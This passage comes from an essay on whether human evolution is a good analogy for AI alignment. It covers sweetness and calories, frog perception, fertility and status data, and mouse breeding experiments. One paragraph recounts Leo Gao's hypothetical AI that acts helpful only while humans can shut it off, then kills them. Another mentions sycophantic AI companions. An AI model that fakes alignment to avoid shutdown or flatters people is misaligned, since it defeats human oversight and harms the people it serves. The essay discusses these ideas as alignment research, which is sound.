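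A more detailed description does not necessarily give better predictions. Another commenter on Sotala's essay objected that it moves from an abstract description of evolution to a detailed one without showing that the detailed one would apply better to new cases. The commenter compared this to overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to past data that it predicts new data badly. For example, "eats ripe fruit" is the most detailed description in the table, and it leads to the wrong prediction about the drink.

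The observer could predict better if she knew how the drive works. The tongue detects sugar immediately, while the body takes much longer to register calories, so a drive that guides people as they choose food probably depends heavily on taste. Yudkowsky's point about the ape and the apple is a more general reason to expect this. Suppose this moves her starting odds to 4:1 in favour of sweetness. Her probability that the man will take the drink rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This useful improvement comes from knowing about tongues and learning, and she can make it on either reading of what evolution's target was.

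### What a frog's eye is for

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar puzzle involving frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory it will also snap at a pellet. This is a mistake if the frog's eye is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small dark moving things.

Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle whether the signal from a frog's eye is about flies or about small dark moving things. Where the small dark moving things are flies, the frog gets the same meal under either description. He also argued that selection cannot favour a pumping heart over a thumping one. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. The frog benefits only if what it swallows is food, so she concludes that the signal is about food and that a frog snapping at a pellet has made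 a mistake. Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's eye and brain respond to, which is a certain size, shade and movement. On her view, the frog has seen the pellet correctly and is merely unlucky that pellets are not nutritious.

Neander drew on experiments in which the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard past toads. The toads hunted a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, and mostly ignored the same strip when it moved upright. Nobody could have predicted this from the fact that toads evolved to catch worms.

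Millikan and Neander would both predict that the frog will snap at the next pellet. They disagree about whether to call this an error. The disagreement over the couple who use contraception is of the same kind. Neander's approach does have a practical advantage, because it requires finding out what the animal responds to. A person who had never seen a frog near a pellet would need that information to predict what the frog would do.

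### Weak and strong versions of the argument

If the observer cannot tell which description is right, she might still want to know how far people's behaviour could differ from what she expects. In the discussion under the essay, Sotala came to think that readers find two different answers to that question in the argument from evolution.

Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument from evolution and rejects a strong one. In the weak version, a drive may have spread because of some effect it had, but it keeps operating whether or not it still has that effect. Developers who train an AI to do X in one context therefore have no particular reason to expect it to keep doing X if the context changes enough. In the strong version, people now behave in ways completely disconnected from what evolution optimized them for, so developers have strong reason to expect the AI to depart from X until its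 behaviour is practically unrecognizable.

The weak version lets the observer predict about as much as she could before the man chose his drink. The strong version is a real forecast, but it depends on treating human history as a clear case of evolution failing to get what it selected for. The trait reading is of some use here. Sotala argues that the strong version works only if evolution consistently selected for one thing. If what it selected for kept changing, as it did with the bacteria and their toxin, that could explain why people do not pursue fitness, without our having to suppose that they departed from an earlier target.

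In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes everyone will agree that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. The more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Such an AI could care somewhat about goodness and still sacrifice much of it for other things.

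Leo Gao, an AI researcher who agreed with most of the essay's facts about evolution, thinks the weak version is reason enough to worry. Gao imagines an AI that wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. While people can switch it off, it works hard to make them happy so that they won't. Once they can't switch it off, it kills them and makes squiggles. Its goal is the same throughout. The people who watched it being helpful were in the same position as the observer after 1,000 meals, because an AI that wanted them to be happy would have behaved the same way.

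Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on a draft of Sotala's essay, has reduced the lesson of evolution to two claims about a learning algorithm that rewards X:

- Claim A is that the models it produces will not necessarily explicitly desire X.
- Claim B is that this remains true even if a model fully understands X and knows that this algorithm produced it.

Almost any animal is a trivial example of claim A, because a mouse, for example, has no concept of fitness. Byrnes could offer only humans as an example of claim B.

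That example still holds on the trait reading, even if X is an appetite for sex, which people understand and want. Differences in fitness determined which gene variants spread, whether or not we call fitness the target, and people who understand this still do not want fitness for its own sake. The example therefore counts against a developer who expects her system to want a high score merely because high scores shaped it. One example is enough to rule out a guarantee, which is all that "not necessarily" does, but it does not tell her how likely the system is to want something else.

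### Old drives and new actions

So far the observer has had to choose among descriptions of a fairly simple drive. Gao points out that some drives would be hard to use for prediction even if the observer described them correctly.

Drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. Some, such as blinking, are so specific that it is hard to separate the goal from the action. Abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other extreme and specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. People have to work that out by reasoning, and they reach different conclusions when their knowledge or circumstances change. In the ancestral environment, a desire for knowledge might have led someone to try all the plants to see which were edible. The same desire now leads people to launch rockets and do abstract mathematics.

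Gao's main example is the eradication of disease. For almost all of human history nobody could wipe out a disease, and many people saw disease as a punishment from the gods or simply accepted it. Then, in a moment by evolutionary standards, people learned to mass-produce medicines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. Gao attributes this to curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which people had all along, though from the outside it might have looked as if they had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

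Even with a perfect description of all three drives, an observer of our ancestors could not have predicted the smallpox campaign without also knowing that viruses exist and that people would learn to make vaccines. "Seeks status" is also a weak basis for prediction, because it covers hunting, building alliances and collecting rare stamps. (Whether people have such a drive is a separate dispute.) A broad description is less likely to be wrong about a new setting, partly because it rules out few behaviors.

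Sotala agrees that old drives can produce very different behaviour but finds this less alarming. If you told people in the distant past that sorcerers had destroyed a disease forever, they would probably understand the motive, though they might wonder why the sorcerers bothered to cure other tribes. People who settled the Pacific islands would have understood a voyage to the Moon. Even a warrior who despised office workers might change his mind if he saw there were other ways to earn love and respect. Sotala expects that we would generally be happy with the result if an AI extended its drives to new situations in a similar way.

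If the listeners in these stories would understand the motives, it is because they had the same motives themselves. A developer, by contrast, may not share her system's drives or know what they are. Gao's squiggle-making AI would easily understand its own history. Continuity is reassuring only if the developer would have wanted the drive that continues.

### True descriptions that do not help

A description can also be correct but the wrong one to use for prediction. Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, discussed this under Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), though they were considering abilities rather than desires. Humans became far more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, and some people infer that AI systems will also improve very suddenly at some point.

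Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had argued against this inference. He reasoned that whatever a process selects for tends to improve gradually, while other things can change abruptly. Chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for making technology or passing on culture, so a sudden jump in culture is not surprising. Developers will select for usefulness all along, so the usefulness of AI systems should improve more smoothly. Christiano acknowledged that one could instead describe evolution as always optimizing for fitness. The lesson would then be about the limits of evolution, which cannot look ahead to what will help later generations.

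Ngo considered these two descriptions roughly equivalent and thought neither was outright wrong. Shah agreed that "always optimizing for fitness" was not wrong, but denied that it was useful. Suppose Shah studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for research on general relativity and learns it quickly because of that background. Someone looking only at the outcome could conclude that Shah had always been optimizing for learning abstract algebra. Shah wrote that this would be "just not useful for predicting my future behavior". Someone who knew that Shah was trying to learn physics could predict much better what Shah would study next.

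Shah admitted that the comparison was too harsh, because the description of evolution is more reasonable than the one about algebra and predicts more. But it helps predict which variants will become common over many generations, while the observer wants to know what her neighbours will do with a new drink.

The discussion also produced the kind of prediction the trait reading needs, with the target named in advance and a result that could prove it wrong. Ngo imagined breeding monkeys by always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. The question was whether they would get there more smoothly than humans did. Shah expected that they would, at least if the breeders could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way, partly because culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities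 are close to the human level. They disagreed about the outcome even though they agreed on what the breeders would be selecting for.

Even a smooth result would not show what the monkeys wanted. They might enjoy building things, or they might have learned that monkeys who build things get better food. The breeders would have named the ability they were selecting for, but several different drives could have produced that ability.

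### Naming drives and forecasting behaviour

The trait reading works best for naming people's drives after the fact. Someone who already knows that people enjoy calorie-free drinks can say that selection favoured a taste for sweetness, and that this taste still influences what people drink. This is more informative than saying that people failed to pursue fitness, which leaves out what they pursued instead. But someone who used the behaviour to choose the description cannot also claim to have predicted that behaviour.

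Forecasting is easier in a familiar setting, and hardly depends on which drive the observer attributes to the man. After watching him eat a thousand ancestral meals, she can predict that at the next one he will choose the food that is both sweetest and richest in calories. She would be right whether she thought he had a drive for sweetness or for calories, so her success would be poor evidence that she had described his drive correctly.

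To predict behavior in a changed setting, she needs the right description of the drive. For a fairly simple drive, she has to know what sets it off. For an abstract one, she also has to know what people will be able to do and what they will believe about the results. The trait reading is a useful reminder to ask about particular drives, but she has to get the answers by studying how the drives work or by finding a case where the possible descriptions lead to different predictions.

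She might even have had access to such a case. The leaves of stevia, a South American shrub, are intensely sweet but provide almost no calories, and people in what is now Paraguay used them to sweeten drinks long before anyone made sucralose. If she had offered her neighbour some of these leaves, and he had kept choosing them after learning that they did nothing for his hunger, she could have shifted her odds well towards sweetness. But she would first have had to suspect that something could be sweet without providing many calories, and a thousand ordinary meals would have given her no reason to suspect this.

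## What people want today from sex, hunting and alliances

Modern life separates things that used to go together, as stevia leaves separate sweetness from calories. Contraception separates sex from children, shops separate meat from hunting, and internet forums let people win the respect of others they will never meet. People's behavior in these cases is evidence about what they want, and the results differ for each drive.

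### Family size before contraception

According to the argument from evolution, the desire for sex stopped leading to descendants when modern contraception arrived. Supporters of the trait reading reply that people have always limited their families, often by cruder means. Parents who did not want another child could leave a newborn to die. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies raise children, reports that the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, killed about one-fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births (38 percent) ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family.

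Foragers limited their families for mostly practical reasons. Parents who keep moving camp can hardly carry two small children each, and their children depend on adults for food well into their teens. Farmers, whose children start work early, have larger families. On this account, a couple who stop at one child are limiting their family as foragers did, but by a much kinder method.

This is good evidence that people were not trying to have as many children as possible even before the pill. But the effect of limiting families on fitness has changed. Suppose a forager who carries one small child between camps has a 60 percent chance of raising it, but if she carries two, each has a 25 percent chance of surviving. Keeping both gives her 0.5 surviving children on average, while abandoning the newborn gives her 0.6. If a modern couple with a spare bedroom had a second child, both children would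 very probably grow up. The couple may be weighing the same desires as the forager, but stopping at one lowers their expected number of surviving children, whereas her decision raised hers.

Foragers also cannot have kept their families too small, because a population that stays below replacement eventually disappears. Our ancestors must have raised at least two surviving children per woman on average over the long run.

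### Fertility now

Many populations no longer have enough children to replace themselves. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that births per woman worldwide have fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries below 2.1, the usual figure for replacement, and the UN projects a world average of 1.8 by 2100, as Università Cattolica (2025) reports. At 1.8, each generation would be about 86 percent as large as the one before, and the sixth would be less than half the size of the first.

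In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that global fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time, even counting past wars and pandemics. The UN's central projection puts that fall about two decades away. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 children per woman than 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They also find that the recent decline has happened mainly outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling, which makes it hard to blame on professional careers. They conjecture that modern life in general has made having a third child harder and remaining childless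 easier.

These figures measure births, which depend on more than people's desires. Women who postpone having children lower the current birth rate even if they eventually have just as many. Some people also have fewer children than they want. Abraham's *Global fertility crisis* describes a UN survey of 14 countries in which nearly one in five people expected to remain childless or to have fewer children than they wanted. In a 2022 study that supporters of the trait reading cite, only 22 percent of respondents neither had nor wanted children. These supporters count the other 78 percent as having or wanting children, though some may have been undecided.

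The desire for children is still common, and it is separate from the desire for sex, since contraception lets people have sex without having children. But people who want only two children count as having this desire, and an average of two is too few to replace a population. The survey and the fertility figures therefore do not conflict. The survey supports the trait reading's claim that people still want children, and the fertility figures support the other side's claim that this desire no longer has the effect that made it spread.

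### What rich people do with their money

A person with more food, land or money can usually support more children. If people valued descendants above other things, the rich should have the largest families, and they once did. *From large, wealthy families to childless success?* (Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler, 2006) combines more than 300 samples from many periods. Before the long fall in birth rates that accompanies industrialization, people of high status had about 17 percent more children than people of low status, but afterwards they had about 30 percent fewer.

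The reversal is not uniform. Skirbekk's *Fertility trends by social status* finds that people with high incomes or good occupations went from having more children than others to having fewer or about the same number, while more education has been associated with smaller families for as long as anyone has measured it. Several studies find that wealthier men in industrial countries have slightly more children than poorer men, largely because poor men are more often childless. Still, these results don't suggest that people have as many children as their wealth could support.

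Researchers in London and Stockholm found that the descendants of small families were better off but fewer in number, according to ProSocial World's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolution*. They had tested, and rejected, the idea that having fewer children leads to more descendants in the long run. On that idea, parents who have one child and pay for a good education might end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who have five.

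### Donors and adoptive parents

Men's neglect of sperm donation is a sharper test, because a donor gets descendants and almost nothing else that a parent gets. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight mentions a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children through donation, and notes that no other way of reproducing produces nearly as many. Women could in principle do something similar. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Ben Pace suggested that a woman could have her eggs removed and have other women bear the children, and guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way.

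Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that a woman who tried this would face a fierce backlash, which might also harm her children. Tekofsky also knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Others thought such people were a small minority, and Tekofsky partly agreed. Backlash is a reasonable concern, and there are also limits on egg donation. But people often work hard to get around rules that keep them from something they badly want, and few people seem even to regret missing the chance to have a thousand children.

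Many people spend a great deal of money to adopt a child who is no more related to them than any stranger's child. This would be puzzling if people wanted descendants as such, and we would also expect sperm donation to be popular. Rob Bensinger proposed a harsher test in the same discussion. Someone who wanted only descendants would seriously consider making their children poorer or less happy if that led to more grandchildren, and would not find the idea revolting.

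But people do care about genetic parenthood. Some couples go through difficult fertility treatment to have a child of their own rather than adopt. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay criticising the use of evolution as an analogy for AI, argues that most people want there to be future people who resemble them, and that this already amounts to wanting their genes passed on. Selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal could easily fill its cells with spare copies of its DNA, but this would not increase its fitness. The argument is a fair correction to the claim that people care about family and not about genes, but it is weakened by how few of the people who want their traits to last try to donate sperm or eggs.

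The observer in the ancestral environment could have predicted some of this if she had known that parents become attached to a baby they can see and hold. She would have expected them to love adopted children and take little interest in children they never met. If she had known only that parents who wanted children left more descendants, she could not have ruled out that people would want descendants anywhere, by any means.

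### Eight billion people

One reply is that humanity's total success is what matters. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell puts that success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to make creatures lose interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs, but nobody has found any. Cannell grants that we would not be here if this had happened to our own ancestors, but that would not explain the absence of ruins left by other species.

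A commenter answered that selection promotes gene variants that increase their *relative* frequency, not large populations. Suppose a population grows from 200 copies of a gene to 400, with one variant going from 100 copies to 150 and the other from 100 to 250. The first variant is now more numerous, but its share has dropped from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, and selection is removing it. People who have one child when they could have had six are like the first variant, however large the world's population is.

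Another commenter accused Cannell of picking an extreme result of a search and then claiming it had been the search's target all along. This is the same circularity that affected the trait reading, though Cannell's argument treats fitness as the target. Cannell replied that the details of evolution's measure make no difference, since humans score well on any reasonable version of it. As a claim about extinction, this is hard to deny. Even at 1.8 births per woman, it would take about sixty generations to undo a ten-thousandfold lead, and by then people who strongly wanted children might well make up most of the population.

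But we can't learn much about what people want from a measure that would take so long to register a change. World population has more than tripled since 1950, even though births per woman fell by more than half, because fewer people died young. People wanted themselves and their children to live, and when they learned how to prevent deaths from infection and hunger, they did so on an enormous scale. If population growth is a success for any drives, it is a success for these. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might even have left fewer people alive today, because our ancestors would have spent less time on the other pursuits that led to industry. One reader doubted that anyone could measure this. We can measure how many babies people have, and the reader thought that number was far better than chance but far below the best possible.

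### Hunting

Hunting is the weakest item on the reply's list. People's ancestors hunted for a very long time, yet most adults in industrial countries never hunt and do not seem to miss it. They eat meat that someone else has killed. If the observer had named the selected trait "hunts animals", she might have predicted that descendants with plenty of spare time would spend it hunting. She would have been right about the European nobles who set aside forests for hunting, but wrong about almost everyone else.

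She could have done better by asking what hunters got out of it. Successful hunters have tended to have more children, but *Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality?* notes that it is unclear whether this is because of the food or the respect that good hunters enjoy. Some evidence points to respect. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) reviews literature showing that the best hunters in foraging societies attract more food-sharing partners, more allies against other men, and more fertile wives. It also cites a study of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, in which men with a newborn in camp brought in more of the foods that people share less widely. These fathers seem to have wanted both admiration and food for their families, since men who wanted only admiration would have had no reason to change what they brought home, and men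 who wanted only to feed their families would have concentrated on those foods all along.

So there are several descriptions of what hunters were after, and modern pastimes separate them.

| Description of the drive | Buying a chicken | Catching fish and putting them back | Playing a difficult video game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills animals to eat | No | No | No |
| Gets food | Yes | No | No |
| Pursues something difficult with skill | No | Yes | Yes |
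| Earns respect through skill | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The drive behind hunting seems to have disappeared only if it is described narrowly, as a drive to hunt. People still have a drive to get food, and most no longer hunt because shops are an easier way to get it. Quite possibly, people never had a separate drive to hunt. They may have learned to do it because they were hungry, because others admired them for it, and because chasing things is fun.

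If that is right, people did not lose a drive when they stopped hunting, because they had hunted to satisfy other desires. It would also mean that "selection favoured hunting, and people want to hunt" was never a good example of getting what was selected for. The broad description, "pursues something difficult with skill", fits both anglers and video-game players, but it would have done little to help the observer predict either.

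### Status and allies

People's interest in status has survived the change of setting much better. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, points out that what counts as high status varies enormously between cultures, but that people everywhere learn to recognise and seek it. They will pursue a career for decades to win prestige by standards that foragers never had, such as how often other academics cite their work. Tyre writes that the common story about condoms does not seem to apply to this drive.

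Some evidence suggests that selection favoured the desire for status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies, chosen partly to avoid the effects of contraception and modern medicine. Each result compared a measure of a man's status (his physical strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence) with a measure of his reproductive success, such as the number of his surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of that figure is about 0.04, so status accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success, in a simple statistical sense.

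This relation is weak, though a weak one can matter over thousands of generations. In a collection of studies comparing male rank with mating success in other primates, the figure was 0.80. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested the idea that status mattered little to reproduction until farming made some men much richer than others, and found no sign of this. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.18 for farmers with ploughs, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools and 0.29 for herders, and these differences were not statistically significant. The figure also did not differ significantly between the four measures of status that the studies used.

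That last result favours a broad description, because hunters, owners of livestock and village leaders all had somewhat more children. The advantage may have come from whatever earned respect locally, rather than from strength alone. But a correlation cannot establish that selection favoured the *desire* for status, since a man might be tall and have many children without caring what anyone thought of him. The studies also cover only men.

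Among the Tsimane, who forage and garden in lowland Bolivia, the markers of status are changing. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of long-running research on them, reports that men still gain prestige from hunting and speaking well, but now also from skill at dealing with markets and towns. Prestigious men have more children within marriage, fewer of those children die, and the men have more affairs. According to a UC Santa Barbara summary, the two main links between a man's status and his number of surviving children are marrying a younger wife and being able to recruit allies.

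In industrial countries, higher status no longer reliably leads to more children, as the reversal in family size shows. An academic who puts off children for a professorship wants status, as her ancestors did, and pursues it very intelligently in a setting they could not have imagined. On the trait reading, this is a striking success. But she may have no descendants, and if the target was fitness, her strong drive for status is part of the reason for the failure.

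### Is it really the same thing?

Tyre wondered in a footnote whether the success was an illusion. Perhaps we call something "social status" only if it is part of the ancestral drive that carried over, in which case the apparent success comes from how we define the term. One reader developed this into an objection, arguing that genes gave people certain desires and that people then formed the concept of human status to describe what they saw each other pursuing. With slightly different genes, they would have pursued something slightly different and called that "status" instead. The reader had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but did not come to want grooming as a result.

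After much criticism, Tyre narrowed the case to the claim that selection can produce a lasting desire for something fairly abstract, although it did not do so for fitness. Some people argue that selection could never have made humans want fitness, because it can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or smooth skin. Male sexual preferences fit this argument, since a man does not usually stop finding a woman attractive on learning that she is infertile. Status fits it badly, because people care about prestige even on an internet forum whose members never see each other's faces, where nobody can list the sights and sounds that make it up. Tyre said explicitly that this does not show that humans turned out as evolution "intended", or that making AI systems want the right things will be easy.

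Another reader thought that even this combined several separate claims. People plan for status over many years, and they understand it through their beliefs about the world as well as through direct sensation. This doesn't imply that they have a single desire for status, or that the desire matches a target someone could have written down beforehand. Most people have various motives loosely connected with status, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether those motives match it.

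Steven Byrnes proposed a mechanism that accounts for some of both sides. He thinks people feel what he calls "Approval Reward" when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with them. The reward depends on the brain using overlapping concepts for "I am happy" and "you are happy". It probably starts with people who are physically present, then spreads to situations the brain treats as similar, such as a kind message from a stranger online. Byrnes thinks this mechanism works for some social desires but would not work for an arbitrary abstract concept such as inclusive fitness, so status is a poor guide to what selection could have done in general.

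If Byrnes is right that people want others to feel good about them, they might be satisfied with a flattering machine that seemed to do so, even though its admiration would bring them no standing among other people. We wouldn't expect this if the drive were for status itself, so "status" describes the drive well only when the admiration comes from people. Byrnes raises the possibility that everyone will get addicted to sycophantic digital friends. A commenter on dynomight's essay expects the opposite, arguing that evolution has given people a general resistance to substitutes for the things that matter most. On this view, people happily accept a sweet with no calories, but most would be horrified to raise a fake child or replace their friends with AI. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter offers data.

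### Scores out of ten

To judge all the drives together, Dynomight scored seven sub-goals from 0 to 10. A 10 means that modern people pursue the goal as strongly as their ancestors did, and a 0 means that they ignore it. The sub-goals come from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, as psychologists revised it in 2010 based on how each goal relates to reproduction. Dynomight admits to making up the scores.

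| Sub-goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2. Friendship gets the lowest score because dynomight thinks most adults could have more friends with moderate effort but do not bother, perhaps because television is an easier substitute. Alliances and status are different, since someone can care intensely about their reputation and rarely see their friends.

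Dynomight included only lasting goals that were closely tied to reproduction in the past. Modern people are very keen on short videos, but counting this as a goal that evolution achieved would be cheating. Dynomight also accepts that selection never favoured a sub-goal for its own sake, since a gene that makes people good at getting laughs from attractive strangers will not spread if they never reproduce. But if selection for fitness happened to make people avoid rotten smells, selecting directly for that avoidance would presumably have worked at least as well.

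Dynomight concludes that people are remarkably faithful to the sub-goals, and that the failure came from splitting fitness into them. No combination of the seven sub-goals would lead a person to give up friends, sex and parenting and devote their life to donating sperm. Dynomight also gives the counterargument that sperm donation is a curiosity, and that birth rates are falling mainly because people do not care enough about parenting, which would mean that the list included the right sub-goal but people's drive to pursue it was too weak.

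This second possibility doesn't show up in the average. Someone who scored 10 on the first six goals and 0 on parenting would average 8.6, higher than dynomight's figure for humanity, and would leave no descendants unless other people raised their children. The 8.2 average is a reasonable summary of one blogger's impressions of whether humans kept their drives. It is little help in judging whether those drives still lead to reproduction, because reproduction depends far more on some of them than on others.

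### How anyone could know what was selected

The comparisons so far assume that selection favoured parental care, food-getting and status-seeking. The philosopher Subrena Smith doubts that we can know this, arguing in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary explanations of present-day behaviour face a "matching problem". To explain a modern desire by an ancestral one, a researcher has to show that the modern desire does the same job as the ancestral one, descends from it, and does that job *because* of that descent. This is hard to show because minds leave no fossils, and people can have similar desires because they had similar experiences.

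Nor can we work backwards from the problems our ancestors faced. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), a summary of the argument, Smith points out that a problem such as avoiding predators breaks down into smaller problems, and each of these into smaller ones still. There may then be no fact about how many mental mechanisms a person has, or what each one is for. Smith thinks this difficulty about levels of description affects ancestral drives as much as modern ones.

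A reply, ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, accepts Smith's conditions and uses reading to illustrate the problem. If everyone could read and had forgotten that people ever couldn't, a researcher might wrongly conclude that selection had favoured reading, because it would be complex, useful and universal. But the reply maintains that the problem can be solved. Smith agrees that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it, as do birds. The same method works for some desires. If we share a trait with related species, and we all probably inherited it from a common ancestor, then the humans in between had it too.

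By this standard, the evidence is stronger for some of the three drives than for others. Mothers care for their young across mammals, and sexual desire is older still. Other primates commonly compete for rank, though human prestige depends much more on skill and generosity than theirs does. The evidence is weakest for a specific human drive to hunt. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys, but people could have learned to hunt from one another, as they learn to read.

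Smith's objection weakens the trait reading more than the fitness reading. We cannot show that people want what selection favoured without knowing what it favoured. But we can show that people do not put fitness first just by observing living people, most of whom turn down the chance of a thousand children. The argument from evolution does need one historical claim, that selection acted on fitness differences among our ancestors, but it does not need a list of what those ancestors wanted.

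Biologists can fill some of the gap by experimenting on other species, but Smith notes that the same experiments on people would usually be unethical or impossible. A researcher who works with mice or foxes can choose a trait, breed only the animals that show it most strongly, and see what else their descendants do.

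## Breeding experiments, where the target is named in advance

A breeder names the target before the first animals mate, so nobody can choose a description afterwards to suit the result, as supporters of the trait reading could in the sweet drink case. Unlike natural selection, a breeder also has a goal. She might want a flock that lays more eggs, and choose which hens to breed by counting each hen's eggs. She can then count the new flock's eggs to see whether she got what she wanted.

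### Mice that run

In 1993 the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues began breeding house mice for running on a wheel. *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice* (Swallow, Carter and Garland, 1998) describes the first ten generations. The team bought 224 mice of a genetically varied strain and let them mate at random for two generations, then set up eight lines that never interbred. In four lines, they bred from the male and the female who ran the most in each family. In the other four, the controls, they picked the breeders at random. Each young mouse spent six days alone in a cage with a wheel attached, and its score was the average number of turns on the last two days.

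By the tenth generation, the two kinds of line had moved well apart:

| | Selected lines | Control lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per day, females | 8,774 | 5,077 | 73% |
| Turns per day, males | 6,056 | 3,437 | 76% |
| Turns per minute of running, females | 17.8 | 11.1 | 60% |
| Turns per minute of running, males | 15.3 | 10.4 | 46% |
| Minutes of running per day, females | 486 | 435 | 12% |
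| Minutes of running per day, males | 392 | 327 | 20% |

Each turn of the wheel is 1.12 metres, so the selected females were running almost 10 kilometres a day. They did it mainly by running faster. The differences in minutes spent running were not statistically significant.

Swallow and colleagues also calculated, from the strength of selection and the share of the variation that mice inherit, that the gains would end at about generation 27, with the selected mice running almost three times as far as the controls. Running levelled off between generations 17 and 27, at 2.5 to 3 times the control level. The prediction was impressive but partly lucky, because it assumed that selection would gradually use up the useful genetic variation. Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, report that this was apparently not why the gains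 stopped. After more than 100 generations, the selected mice still run about three times as far as the controls, according to Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*.

### Whether the mice wanted to run

A mouse might run further because it is physically more capable or because it is keener to run. Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005), in *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, point out that the first explanation predicts large changes in the heart, lungs and muscles, and the second predicts changes in the brain.

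Early evidence suggested that selection had changed the mice's brains more than their bodies. In *Does Behavior Evolve First?*, Khan, Rhodes and colleagues compiled 226 comparisons between selected and control mice from generations 20 to 24, when running was levelling off. Seven measured physical performance, such as sprint speed and the most oxygen a mouse could use on a treadmill, and none of these showed a significant difference. They infer that the original mice could have run much further than they chose to, and that selection had worked mainly on their motivation. (Physical capacity did rise in later generations.) Ritalin and cocaine, which act on the brain's dopamine system, reduced the selected mice's running but had little effect on the controls. When researchers locked the wheels, the selected females spent more time than the controls climbing in them, apparently trying to run.

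Khan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures motivation directly. Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, came closer by making mice press a lever to release the brake on a running wheel for a fixed time. If selection had made mice want to run, the selected mice should have pressed the lever more readily than the controls.

When a lever press earned only 90 seconds of running, the selected mice worked less for it than the control mice did. In the last 90-second session, 15 of the 16 controls earned all 20 runs on offer, but only 2 of the 15 selected mice did. When a press earned 30 minutes, 15 controls and 12 selected mice earned all 20, so the selected mice could learn what the lever did. After the runs went back to 90 seconds, most of the selected mice gradually stopped pressing it.

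Belke and Garland suggest that breeding for the distance run over whole days made long runs more rewarding at the expense of short ones. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the selected mice need more than 90 seconds to reach a speed they like. Under either explanation, "wants to run" describes the selected mice poorly. "Wants a long run" fits better, but the researchers arrived at it only after seeing what the mice did with the lever. They had bred these mice for 41 generations and knew exactly how they had chosen every breeder, yet they still expected the wrong result when the setting changed slightly.

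### Correlated response

Selecting for one trait also moves other traits that share genes with it, which geneticists call a correlated response. The short antennae that spread along with the moths' pale wings were an example. An equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in 1979, the multivariate breeder's equation, gives the size of the effect:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the list of changes in the average of each trait over one generation. β is the list of selection gradients, which measure how strongly the breeder favours each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table containing the additive genetic variance of each trait and the covariance between each pair. With two traits, the equation becomes:

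Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each trait changes by its own genetic variance times the selection on it, plus the genetic covariance between the two traits times the selection on the other.

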